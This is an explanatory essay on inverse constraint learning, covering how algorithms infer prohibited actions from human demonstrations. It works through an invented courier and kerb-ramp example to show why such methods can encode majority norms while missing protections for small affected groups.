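# Learning prohibited actions from demonstrations and the risk of encoding only majority norms

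## What it means to learn a prohibition from behaviour

Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people may not do from records of what they do. An engineer supplies a description of a task and recordings of people doing it. The program then looks for options that would have served the task better but that nobody took, and marks some of them as prohibited. Many papers call this "inverse constrained reinforcement learning". Most of the work concerns robots and self-driving cars, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also lists medical dosing and the analysis of team sports among the possible uses.

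Rules learned from demonstrations reflect the behaviour of the people who were recorded. For many rules this does no harm, because those people have as much reason as anyone to follow them. It matters more when a rule exists to benefit others, and most when those others belong to a small group that the people recorded seldom meet.

### States, actions, rewards and constraints

In these methods, a state is the situation at one moment, which for a car includes its position, its speed and the cars around it. An action is something the driver can do next, such as braking. The reward is a number that scores each action in each state, and the program tries to maximise the total. For a delivery, the reward might be minus the minutes taken. A constraint is a limit that applies regardless of the reward. In the simplest case, it is a list of state-action pairs that must never occur. A demonstration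 is a record of each state and action in one run through the task. The person who produced it is the demonstrator, whom most papers call the "expert".

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the starting point for much of the later research, gives the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine can do no better. Both limits count as constraints under the paper's definition. The record of the car's movements looks the same whether the driver could not go faster or was not supposed to, so the program recovers only the limit, and a person has to supply the reason for it. From here on, the limits discussed are like the speed limit, and "constraint" and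 "prohibition" mean the same thing.

Constraints also differ in strictness. Nobody may ever break a hard constraint, while a soft constraint allows breaches as long as their average cost stays within a budget. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues motivate soft constraints with the example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency, trading a collective norm against a personal aim. This allowance seems sensible, but as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, a soft constraint also permits a very costly act if the chance of getting into the situation is small enough to keep the average within the budget.

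### The core inference

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the reasoning with a cartoon. A walker is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and can cross by either of two bridges, the lower of which is on the shorter route. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator where engineers train the program has no lion. A program that only maximises the reward therefore takes the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route. In the simulator this looks like a mistake, because it gives up reward for nothing. If we assume that the expert does not make such mistakes, something must be wrong with the lower bridge, and the program can learn to avoid it without any notion of lions.

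If an act would have raised the reward and the demonstrators never did it, it was probably off limits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the aim as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen and did not. Demonstrations therefore reveal a prohibition only where breaking it would have raised the reward. Scobee and Sastry tried their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid where the true rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations contained that move, but the algorithm did not infer the ban, because the goal lay to the right along the bottom edge and hardly anyone would have moved up and left anyway.

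Another experiment tested the method on people. Volunteers first walked across an empty floor, and the reward estimated from their walks depended mostly on distance. Then 16 volunteers crossed a floor with an obstacle in the way. From their detours alone, the algorithm inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. This is an encouraging first test on human behaviour, but a very easy case, since every volunteer had the same reason to walk round the obstacle and no reason to walk into it.

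The inference depends heavily on the reward. If the engineers do not know what the walker wanted, a detour may only mean that the upper bridge has a better view. Many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour, so most researchers assume the reward is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) calls that assumption often unrealistic and offers a method that doesn't need it. Kim and colleagues object that this method treats anything not demonstrated as unsafe, so the learner can do little more than replay mixtures of what it has seen.

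Even when the reward is known, the same behaviour can fit more than one set of prohibitions. Someone who walks round the middle of a room may be avoiding only the middle, or the middle and a corner that was never on the way. The usual answer is to prefer the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour, so that the program doesn't ban everything nobody happened to do. The program therefore treats an act as permitted when the demonstrations leave its status unclear.

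### Why not simply write the rule down?

Often nobody can write a prohibition down in full. The right gap to leave when merging on a motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather. In a slow, dense queue on a dry day, drivers merge into spaces that would be reckless at full speed in the rain. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers also set themselves an implicit speed limit and minimum distance, based partly on the rules of the road and partly on social norms, and tend to keep further away from trucks. A regulator's table of distances could still miss most of this. Other rules are so obvious that people forget to state them. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose owner asks for toast without thinking to add that it should not break the plates.

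The program could instead copy the demonstrators by learning which action they took in each situation. Copying is known to compound errors, because a small error puts the program in a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, where it makes a larger one. It also transfers poorly to environments that behave differently. Another option, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the reward that the demonstrators were pursuing. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a reward transfers better than copied behaviour because it specifies the aim, which can stay the same when a slight change in the environment makes the old behaviour useless.

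A large enough penalty in the reward would also keep the program away from the forbidden act. Liu and colleagues use a small example in their survey to explain why one might still use a constraint. Two paths lead to a goal. The shorter one passes through a certain place and earns a reward of 10, while the longer one avoids that place and earns 9. The demonstrators always take the longer path. One can explain this with a constraint that forbids entering the place or with a penalty for entering it. The penalty must be greater than 1 to make the longer path better. If it is 1.5, the shorter path earns only 8.5, and both explanations predict exactly what the demonstrators did.

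Then the task changes, and the longer path earns only 8. The shorter path still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so the program takes it and goes through the place that every demonstrator avoided. With the constraint, the program keeps to the longer path, and would do so even if that path earned only 5.

A constraint appeals to anyone the rule protects because no saving of time, however large, justifies an exception. But the demonstrations in the example show only that avoiding the place was worth more than 1 to the people recorded, which is not enough to establish a constraint. If they were avoiding a muddy patch, the penalty describes their behaviour better and the constraint is far too strict. Treating the avoidance as a prohibition is a choice the engineer makes before looking at any data.

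There is a second limit on how well constraints carry over. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the learned constraint rules out more than the thing the demonstrator was avoiding. For a driver in a forest, it rules out every combination of position and speed from which that driver, in that car, can no longer avoid hitting a tree. The same rule is too lax for a vehicle with worse brakes. This does not flatly contradict Anwar and colleagues, who report that constraints learned from one simulated body worked for agents with other bodies and other rewards, since bodies can differ in ways that don't affect the rule. But it does mean that a prohibition inferred from human behaviour depends partly on human abilities, such as how fast people can stop or get out of the way.

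### The courier and the kerb ramp

Suppose that a company wants a robot to deliver parcels, and records its human couriers at work to learn what the robot must not do. The reward for each delivery is minus the time it takes. At many addresses the quickest place to stop is across the kerb ramp, the short slope between the pavement and the road. In 2% of deliveries, a wheelchair user is waiting to use the ramp. The courier could stop elsewhere, but the wheelchair user may have no other way on or off that stretch of pavement.

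The robot should learn not to stop across the ramp when somebody needs it. In the great majority of recordings nobody is waiting and couriers stop on the ramp, which the program correctly takes as evidence that stopping there is allowed. Whether it learns the rule therefore depends on the few recordings in which somebody is waiting. The couriers in them have to drive on to another spot, and the company has to have recorded the waiting person. If the description of the state includes the parcel, the van and the street but no wheelchair user, the program cannot express the rule, let alone learn it.

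The expert who avoids the lower bridge is protecting himself from the lion. The volunteers who walked round the obstacle were avoiding injury, and a driver who merges too tightly risks damaging his own car as well as the other one. In all these cases the demonstrator risks harm to himself by breaking the rule, so his behaviour is good evidence that there is a rule. The courier who blocks the ramp saves time without being harmed. His behaviour is evidence of the wheelchair user's interests only so far as he notices them and gives way to them, out of decency or for fear of a fine.

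So the rule protects people other than those recorded. The wheelchair user belongs to the affected group, meaning the people who bear the consequences of an act, whether or not they are among the demonstrators. A minority protection is a prohibition whose breach mainly harms members of a small group, and a majority norm is a rule that most demonstrators follow in the recordings. Inverse constraint learning may capture majority norms and miss minority protections, even if every courier is recorded accurately and the algorithm works as intended.

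### What people do, approve of and owe

The word "norm" can mean what most couriers do or what most of them approve of. Their behaviour is on record, but one would have to ask them what they approve of. A courier may say that blocking a ramp in front of a waiting wheelchair user is wrong, and still do it at the end of a long shift. People also sometimes comply with a parking rule that they think is silly.

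What the wheelchair user is owed is a separate question from what couriers do or believe. If she has a claim to use the ramp, that claim does not weaken because most couriers ignore it, because most of them have never needed a ramp and honestly think blocking it for a minute does no harm, or because few people are in her position. People disagree about who gets to settle what she is owed, and neither a recording nor an opinion poll of couriers resolves that disagreement. Inverse constraint learning, however, only has access to what people did.

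Researchers infer prohibitions from behaviour by assuming that demonstrators obey them. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm learns a constraint only if no demonstration violates it. They justify treating demonstrations as rule-abiding on the grounds that someone selected which ones to provide, which is reasonable when an engineer demonstrates a task to a robot arm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still assumes optimal demonstrators who obey the constraint and, in its main setting, a known reward. Even when researchers allow demonstrators to differ, they tend to let them differ in something other than the constraints they follow. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that existing methods typically assume a single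 expert or several with identical objectives. Their own method handles experts with different objectives, but it looks for constraints that all of them share.

Recordings of ordinary people come with no such guarantee, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper. They built a driving test from recordings of German motorway traffic but could not use the human drivers as demonstrators, because nobody knows which constraints those drivers were obeying, so there was nothing to check the learned constraints against. Instead, they trained artificial drivers on limits they had set themselves, a speed of at most 40 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m from other cars. In a separate experiment with simulated robots, they let 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations break the rule. The more violations there were, the more often the trained programs broke the rule too, and even the most robust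 method did markedly worse at 80%.

Those violations came from random actions, which is a mild form of the problem because random lapses are spread over many kinds of acts. Couriers in a hurry lapse in the same way, by choosing the spot that saves time, which is the act the rule is meant to exclude. The company can't simply keep only the couriers who respect the ramp, because to identify them it would need to know the rule already and know that it was worth checking.

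## How algorithms infer constraints from demonstrations

Engineers who assume that demonstrators obey the rules still have to work out what those rules are. People leave countless things undone in any recording, and most of these omissions don't indicate a rule. A courier who never drives through a pedestrian arcade is probably avoiding it, but one who never circles the block three times before stopping has no reason to. A program therefore needs to measure how surprising each omission is. Scobee and Sastry took their measure from earlier work on inferring rewards.

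### From rewards to probabilities

A trajectory is one complete run through a task, with every state and action in it. Under the "maximum entropy" model, the probability that somebody produces a given trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how closely people stick to the task. If β is very large, they almost always choose the best option, and if it is zero, they choose at random. In between, they usually choose well but sometimes don't.

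Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their later formulas by assuming that the reward already has the right scale. This is a strong assumption because changing the reward's units changes the model's predictions. If the reward is minus the number of minutes a trip takes, the model makes a route that is one minute longer about 2.7 times less likely. If the reward counts seconds instead, the same extra minute makes the route almost impossible. The formula is also exact only when each action has a single possible outcome, as on a simple grid. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists several adaptations for environments where chance affects the outcome.

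Suppose a commuter can walk to the station through the park in 10 minutes, along the high street in 11, or along the canal path in 14. With a reward of minus one per minute, the model assigns these routes the probabilities in the middle column.

| Route | Minutes | Probability with no ban | Probability with the park banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 72% | 0% |
| High street | 11 | 27% | 95% |
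| Canal path | 14 | 1% | 5% |

Suppose the recordings contain ten walks, all along the high street. Without a ban, the chance of this would be less than two in a million.

### Deleting trajectories

Adding a constraint to the model removes all trajectories that break it and redistributes their probability among the rest. Banning the park makes the high street the most likely route and raises the chance that all ten walks follow it to about 62%. Banning only the canal path would change little, because the model already gave that route a low probability.

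Scobee and Sastry start by treating all possible constraints as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint given the demonstrations is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, so they call their method maximum likelihood constraint inference. The demonstrated trajectories and their rewards are fixed, so a constraint can affect their probability in only two ways. If it forbids something that happens in one of the trajectories, that trajectory becomes impossible and the probability of the whole set drops to zero. A single recorded walk through the park would therefore rule out the ban on the park, even if a thousand other walks went round it. If the constraint forbids nothing the demonstrators did, it can only reduce Z, which makes the demonstrations more probable.

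The best constraint excludes trajectories with the highest total probability without excluding any demonstration. Since trajectories with a high reward are more probable, this criterion is a computable version of the intuition that tempting acts nobody commits are probably prohibited.

### One constraint at a time

If the program may ban any combination of states and actions, the best-fitting answer is always to ban everything that does not appear in the demonstrations. In the example, it would ban the park and the canal path and predict the high street with certainty. Scobee and Sastry discuss a few ways to avoid this. Engineers can list plausible constraints in advance and let the program choose only from those. They can also penalise large sets of constraints, although the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

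Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time. Each candidate constraint bans a single state, action or feature, meaning a property of a situation, such as being on grass. For each candidate, the program calculates what share of the trajectories expected under the current model would violate it. It discards the candidates that any demonstration violates, adds the remaining one with the largest share, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

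This procedure is greedy because each round picks the best next constraint without considering which constraints would work best together. Even so, after two rounds the chosen constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and the figure never falls below about 63% for any number of rounds.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions are from what the demonstrators did. For each trajectory, one divides its share of the demonstrations by the probability the model assigns to it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by that share. The divergence is the sum of these values, and it is zero if the predictions match the demonstrations exactly. The probability of the demonstrations would work less well as a stopping rule because it falls with every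 demonstration added, even when the model fits each one equally well.

The loop ends when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold the engineer has chosen. In the commuter example, banning the park reduces the divergence from 1.33 to 0.05. Banning the canal path as well would remove the remaining 0.05, but with a threshold of 0.1 that reduction is too small, so the canal path stays open.

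If a constraint removes a share m of the model's current probability, the probability of every remaining trajectory rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the divergence falls by −ln(1 − m). At a threshold of 0.1, a constraint must remove more than about 9.5% of the probability. The algorithm will not add a rule that is broken in fewer than 9.5% of runs under the current model, however faithfully the demonstrators keep it. More recordings would not help, because m depends on the model's probabilities. The algorithm is therefore likely to miss a rule about the kerb ramp, where somebody is waiting in only 2% of deliveries.

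### The grid and the obstacle

The threshold explains why the algorithm missed the ban on moving up and to the left in the grid experiment. The model assigned that move almost no probability, so banning it would have removed almost no probability. At the threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly found constraints of all three kinds (on a feature, an action and a state).

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws each time. Lowering the threshold led to more false constraints, and adding demonstrations led to fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the recordings closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false, so checking only how well the result reproduced the recorded behaviour would not have revealed the errors.

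In the experiment with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and considered only bans on squares. The algorithm left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked for the same reason that it missed the diagonal move. Once it had banned a few squares in the middle, the model gave little probability to anyone reaching the others, so banning them too would have improved the fit too little. A lower threshold would have caught them, but might also have added to the three squares already marked wrongly. The marked squares accounted for the detours but did not cover the whole obstacle, so a robot that started from somewhere else might have driven into an unmarked part of it.

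### Replacing the list with a neural network

This method needs a complete list of states and a description of what every action leads to. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list all the combinations. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list of bans with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the numbers for its steps, so one clearly forbidden step brings it close to zero.

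The training alternates between two steps. First, a second program learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints. Then the engineers compare its trajectories with the demonstrations and adjust the network, raising its output for what the demonstrators did and lowering it for what the program did. These adjustments cancel out where the two behave alike, so the network marks down only behaviour that earns the program reward but that the demonstrators avoid. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a program on a grid first heads straight for its goal. The demonstrators never went that way, so the network marks part of the direct path as forbidden, and the program tries another path. This repeats until its route matches theirs.

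A flexible network trained on few demonstrations could easily mark almost everything as forbidden. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the scores of the trajectories fall below 1, which pushes the network towards the fewest constraints that still explain the demonstrations. The engineer chooses the size of the penalty, as with the stopping threshold.

Researchers tested the method on simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards but were forbidden to go more than three units back. One robot's state was described by 113 numbers, far too many for its possible states to be listed. The trained robots learned to respect the limit and earned about as much reward as the demonstrators. An adapted imitation method did equally well, and a simple classifier did much worse.

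The three methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to other robots, including one with two of its four legs disabled. Robots under the constraints from the two rival methods never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraints. Those methods had apparently forbidden so much that the new robots could no longer perform the task, a failure that violation counts alone would not have shown.

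### Constraints that hold on average

Anwar and colleagues try to learn hard constraints. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn soft constraints, which only have to hold on average. Their example is a limit of three units of energy, which nine trips using two units each and one using twelve would satisfy.

Gaurav and colleagues train a network that assigns a cost to each action in each state, and the total cost of a run must stay within a fixed budget on average. Their algorithm first finds the behaviour that gets the most reward within the budget. It then adjusts the network to raise the cost of the behaviour found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. Repeating these steps gradually pushes any behaviour that gets more reward than the demonstrators' over the budget. Gaurav and colleagues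 prove that an idealised version ends up behaving like the demonstrators, provided that only one behaviour is optimal. The version they ran uses simpler steps and has no such guarantee.

On four small simulated tasks, they measured the average squared difference between the learned constraint and the true one. Their method's error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. They mostly kept the published settings for that method and concede that it may need more careful tuning for each new constraint, so the true difference is probably smaller.

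A soft constraint can be learned even if the demonstrations contain a few violations, so it suits recordings of ordinary people better than a method that can fail because of a single violation. But sensor errors, moments of inattention and shortcuts that people deliberately take whenever they benefit all count toward the same limit on violations.

Demonstrators who perform badly for other reasons cause a different problem. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would then infer different constraints, under which the poor performance is optimal. For example, if a courier takes a longer route out of habit, the network would learn that the shorter route is forbidden. The same algorithm can therefore infer a rule from a habit, and it can also treat a real violation as acceptable.

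### Several answers to the same question

Comparing probabilities does not always single out one set of prohibitions, because several sets can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose that the path through a park has a gate at each end. Banning the east gate, the west gate or the path between them rules out the same walks to the station, so all three bans receive the same score. They differ only when somebody starts from a bench in the middle of the park. Gaurav and colleagues call this a known problem and mention methods that produce a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single answer. Such a distribution shows the engineer where the recordings leave room for doubt, but it cannot remove that doubt, and the robot still has to act in the doubtful cases.

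When the demonstrations don't show whether an act is prohibited, the algorithm uses a default. A permissive default treats an act as allowed unless the demonstrations give evidence against it. Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold and Anwar and colleagues' penalty on extra constraints both work this way. This default rests on a guess that most of what people happen not to do is harmless.

A restrictive default treats an act as forbidden unless the demonstrations show it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, by David Lindner and colleagues, comes closest to this. As Qadri and colleagues describe the method, it summarises each set of demonstrations by the average amount of each feature, and the averages for any new behaviour must be a mixture of these summaries. Suppose one demonstrator's trips average four minutes on a cycle path and none on grass, while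 another's average none on the cycle path and two on grass. A program may average two minutes on the cycle path and one on grass, an even mixture of the two, but not four minutes on the cycle path and two on grass.

If the features capture everything that matters, costs add up over them, and every demonstrator stays within the budget, then any mixture of their behaviors is guaranteed to stay within the budget too, whatever the costs are. The method therefore doesn't need a known reward. The drawback is the narrowness that Kim and colleagues criticized. A courier robot trained this way might refuse a suitable parking space because no demonstrator had stopped in a similar one.

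Which default is better depends on the consequences of each mistake. For a robot arm in a fenced-off cell, forbidding too much wastes time and permitting too much may break the arm, and the same company bears both losses. When a permissive mistake harms somebody outside the company, the company has less reason to prefer the restrictive default, which would reduce its deliveries. Even the restrictive default would not protect the wheelchair user if the recorded couriers block the ramp while she waits, because both defaults treat what the demonstrators did as allowed.

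### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

Qadri and colleagues consider a driver in a forest. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which a crash has become inevitable. They show that the constraint learned from demonstrations matches the tube.

A driver who avoids the failure set (here, the trees) behaves exactly like a driver who avoids the whole tube, meaning every state from which a crash is unavoidable. A driver who never crashes can't have entered the tube, and a driver who stays out of the tube never reaches a tree. The two therefore can't be told apart from recordings of their driving.

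The second part of the proof concerns a network that compares the demonstrator with a program under no constraints. In the idealised case, the program behaves randomly enough to visit every state, while the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The ratio of the program's visits to the demonstrator's is then infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the network recovers the tube exactly. The proof requires demonstrators to cover the entire safe region, which Qadri and colleagues acknowledge is hard to ensure in practice, though they add that recordings of many different tasks make this easier.

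Qadri and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a car had to avoid a circular obstacle. They used two versions of the car, one that could accelerate and turn quickly and one with less than half that range of control. For each version, they trained the network on about 200 demonstrations and separately calculated the true tube with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, with errors where the demonstrations were sparse. For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. They suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who mostly used agile simulated robots, thought they were recovering the obstacle itself.

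A constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle is too strict for an agile one, which could safely go closer. If a vehicle has weaker brakes than the demonstrator's, the learned constraint is too lax, but a program can make up for this by planning ahead with an accurate model of those brakes. It then has to keep the vehicle further from the tree than necessary, because it adds its own safety margin to the one already included in the demonstrator's tube.

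Qadri and colleagues propose learning constraints from several vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. The result should be closer to the failure set, but they have not tested this. For recordings of people, the same idea would mean including demonstrators who move and stop at different speeds. An engineer might instead describe the states by features that do not depend on the vehicle.

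### Learning from safe recordings alone

All methods that train a network in rounds have to try high-reward behaviour to discover that the demonstrators avoid it, and they break the unknown rule in the process. This harms nobody in a simulator, but few simulators include everything that matters on a real street. Some recent methods use stored data instead, but they need recordings of both good and bad behaviour, and someone has to produce the bad ones.

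Zhang and colleagues need only recordings of safe behaviour, because they generate the bad behaviour inside a model. They train a network on the demonstrations to predict what each action leads to, then take a short stretch of a demonstration and change its actions slightly at random. The network predicts where the altered actions would have led and how much reward they would have earned. It does the same for the demonstrator's own actions, so that both reward estimates contain similar prediction errors. If the altered version earns more, the program treats it as probably forbidden and raises the constraint value along that stretch.

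An altered version may earn more in the short run but lead somewhere bad, as when a car speeds up just before a dead end. Each total therefore includes an estimate of what can still be earned after the stretch ends. Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative that earns more must break a constraint at some point, provided that this estimate and the predictions are correct and the demonstrator's behaviour is the best that the rules allow. If the alternative broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have done better by choosing it. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they treat a higher total as a sign of a violation rather than as proof.

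The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with limits. If no limit is in the way, no small change to an optimal action can improve the total. So if a small change would have improved the total and the demonstrator did not make it, a limit must have prevented it. That limit lies in the direction of the change. The method's full name, Counterfactual KKT, refers to these alternatives that the demonstrator did not take.

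In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area of their overlap by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main rival method that learns from stored data. On five simulated robots, the rival methods received 50,000 recorded steps of good behaviour and 200,000 of poorer behaviour, while theirs learned its constraint from the good behaviour only. It still led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE, but earned less reward on three of the five tasks.

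The accuracy of an inferred constraint can depend heavily on the demonstrator. In a test with a simpler kind of constraint, the engineers knew the form of the rule in advance, for instance that the robot must not go back beyond some point, and the method only had to find the point. From a single demonstration, it estimated −2.98 for one robot, where the true value was −3. For another robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to that robot's demonstration, which was further from optimal.

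The underlying idea is older. Scobee and Sastry describe a 2018 method by Glen Chou and colleagues that sampled trajectories with a higher reward than the demonstrations and treated the places only those trajectories visited as possible constraints. The method had no principled way to rank these possibilities. Chou also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which adds learned predictions and a neural network. The predictions are least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the alternative trajectories lie.

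Other recent work does without an explicit constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to judging whole trajectories by multiplying the scores of their steps. If a trajectory has 50 steps and the network gives each a 95% probability of being safe, the product is only about 8%, so a program may reject the trajectory even though no single step looks dangerous. Yet if the reward is high enough, the program may accept a trajectory that passes through states for which the network's safety estimates are quite uncertain.

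SafeQIL evaluates individual actions by what they are likely to lead to. An action earns the normal reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere. The method also discourages the program from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrated behaviour in the most similar familiar state. Because the penalty doesn't apply to the whole run, a program that strays from familiar states can still earn the normal reward by returning to them. SafeQIL therefore lies between the two defaults, since unfamiliarity counts against an action without ruling it out.

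Papadopoulos and Vouros train their program on its own attempts as well as on safe recordings. It does not produce a list of prohibitions, so an engineer who wants to know whether such a program has learned the rule about kerb ramps has to put the robot in front of an occupied ramp and watch what it does.

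## A worked calculation of how a minority protection is missed

Whether a robot learns from couriers to keep off an occupied kerb ramp depends on how often they meet somebody waiting there, how much time they would save by blocking it, and whether they ever block it. Scobee and Sastry's method is simple enough to work this out by hand. The calculation below applies published formulas to invented figures for the couriers, and none of the papers named here includes such a calculation.

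### What the rule adds to the fit

Suppose a courier can either stop across the ramp at each address or drive on to a space that takes about 1.4 minutes longer. With a reward of minus one per minute, the maximum entropy model gives the ramp a probability of 80% and the other space 20%. These probabilities are the same whether or not anybody is waiting, because the model has no rule about that yet. In 2% of the recorded deliveries, a wheelchair user is waiting when the courier arrives. Suppose for now that every courier leaves the ramp clear for her.

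The candidate rule forbids stopping on the ramp while somebody is waiting. In the 98% of deliveries where nobody is waiting, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, a factor of 1. In the other 2%, it removes the ramp, which had a probability of 80%. The probability of the other space, which the couriers used, therefore rises from 20% to 100%, a factor of 5. The KL divergence falls by the average natural logarithm of these factors, which is 0.98 × ln 1 + 0.02 × ln 5 ≈ 0.032.

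More generally, let q be the encounter rate, the share of recorded deliveries in which somebody is waiting, and let v be the probability that the model without the rule blocks the ramp in front of her. If every courier complies, then

gain = q × −ln(1 − v)

A gain of 0.032 is below the stopping threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm leaves the rule out even though no courier ever broke it.

In this formula, the gain depends on how often couriers meet the wheelchair user and how much they would benefit from ignoring her, not on how much harm they cause her. It would be 0.032 whether the blocked ramp delayed her by a minute or left her stranded for an hour.

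The algorithm adds a rule much more readily if it matters at every address. Suppose that couriers must not stop on tram tracks, that every street has them, and that stopping there would save the same 1.4 minutes. Then q is 1 and the gain is 1.61, fifty times the ramp rule's gain. The algorithm would add this rule even if the model's probability of a breach were only 10%. It would add the ramp rule, at an encounter rate of 2%, only if that probability were above 99.3%.

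This calculation treats the wheelchair user's presence as part of the situation in which the delivery starts, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The earlier figure of 9.5% for the share of runs that a constraint must remove came from a formula with a single sum over all runs. Applied to the ramp, that formula would move probability from deliveries where somebody is waiting to deliveries where nobody is, as if the rule made wheelchair users less likely to be there. The gain would then be −ln(1 − 0.02 × 0.8), or 0.016. Treating her presence as given is more realistic and makes the gain from the rule twice as large.

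The courier may not see her until he turns into the street, so her presence is a chance event. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) adapts the method to such cases, using a model in which each choice can depend on what has already happened but not on later chance events. The method calculates how much a new constraint raises the likelihood of the demonstrations by working backwards from the end of the task and averaging the logarithm of the change at each chance event. If the courier has no other decision to make before the ramp comes into view, the average is again 2% of 1.61, or 0.032.

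### More recordings of the same kind

If the company records ten times as many deliveries, it gets ten times as many encounters, but their share remains 2% and the gain remains 0.032. With v at 80%, the algorithm adds the rule only if q is above about 6.2%.

The required rate falls as blocking the ramp saves more time:

| Minutes saved by blocking the ramp | Probability that the model blocks it (v) | Encounter rate needed |
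|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 7.6% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.0% |

At an encounter rate of 2%, the algorithm would learn the rule only if the couriers lost about five minutes each time they complied.

If the reward were measured in seconds, the gain would be about 1.7 and the algorithm would add the rule immediately. But the model would also predict that couriers almost always take a free ramp, which the engineer can check against the deliveries where nobody is waiting. If couriers take the ramp in about 80% of those deliveries, the scale in minutes is right, and so is the gain of 0.032.

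An encounter rate above 6.2% is necessary but may not be enough, because the algorithm first tests the candidate that removes the most probability. With q at 7%, the ramp rule removes 5.6% and its gain is 0.113, which would pass. But suppose couriers also never use a certain back street, which the model gives a probability of 6% in every delivery. The algorithm tests a ban on that street first, because it removes more probability. The ban's gain is only 0.062, so the algorithm stops without testing the ramp rule. McPherson and colleagues instead rank candidates by how much they raise the likelihood of the demonstrations, which puts the ramp rule first.

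The company can change the mix of its recordings rather than just the number. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes one such approach, which chooses the starting points and goals for new demonstrations that would most reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. Suppose the company has 1,000 recordings, 20 of them with somebody waiting. Staging 45 more deliveries with a wheelchair user at the ramp would raise the share to 6.2% and bring the gain just past the threshold, which no number of ordinary recordings would do.

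### A single breach

The calculation so far assumes that every courier complies. Suppose instead that couriers block the ramp in 10% of encounters, perhaps because they are running late. A single violation is enough to discard a candidate rule, so this one survives only if the recordings contain no violations. If violations are independent, the probability of that after n encounters is 0.9ⁿ.

| Recorded deliveries | Encounters at a rate of 2% | Chance of no breach if couriers block the ramp in 1% of encounters | Chance of no breach if they block it in 10% |
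|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 13% | less than one in a billion |

More recordings therefore make the rule more likely to be missed. A company with 10,000 deliveries would probably miss it even if its couriers respected it 99% of the time. Any hard constraint faces the same problem, including the one about tram tracks. But couriers have a stronger reason to keep off the tracks than to keep the ramp clear, because they may lose their van if they stop on the tracks and risk little by blocking the ramp.

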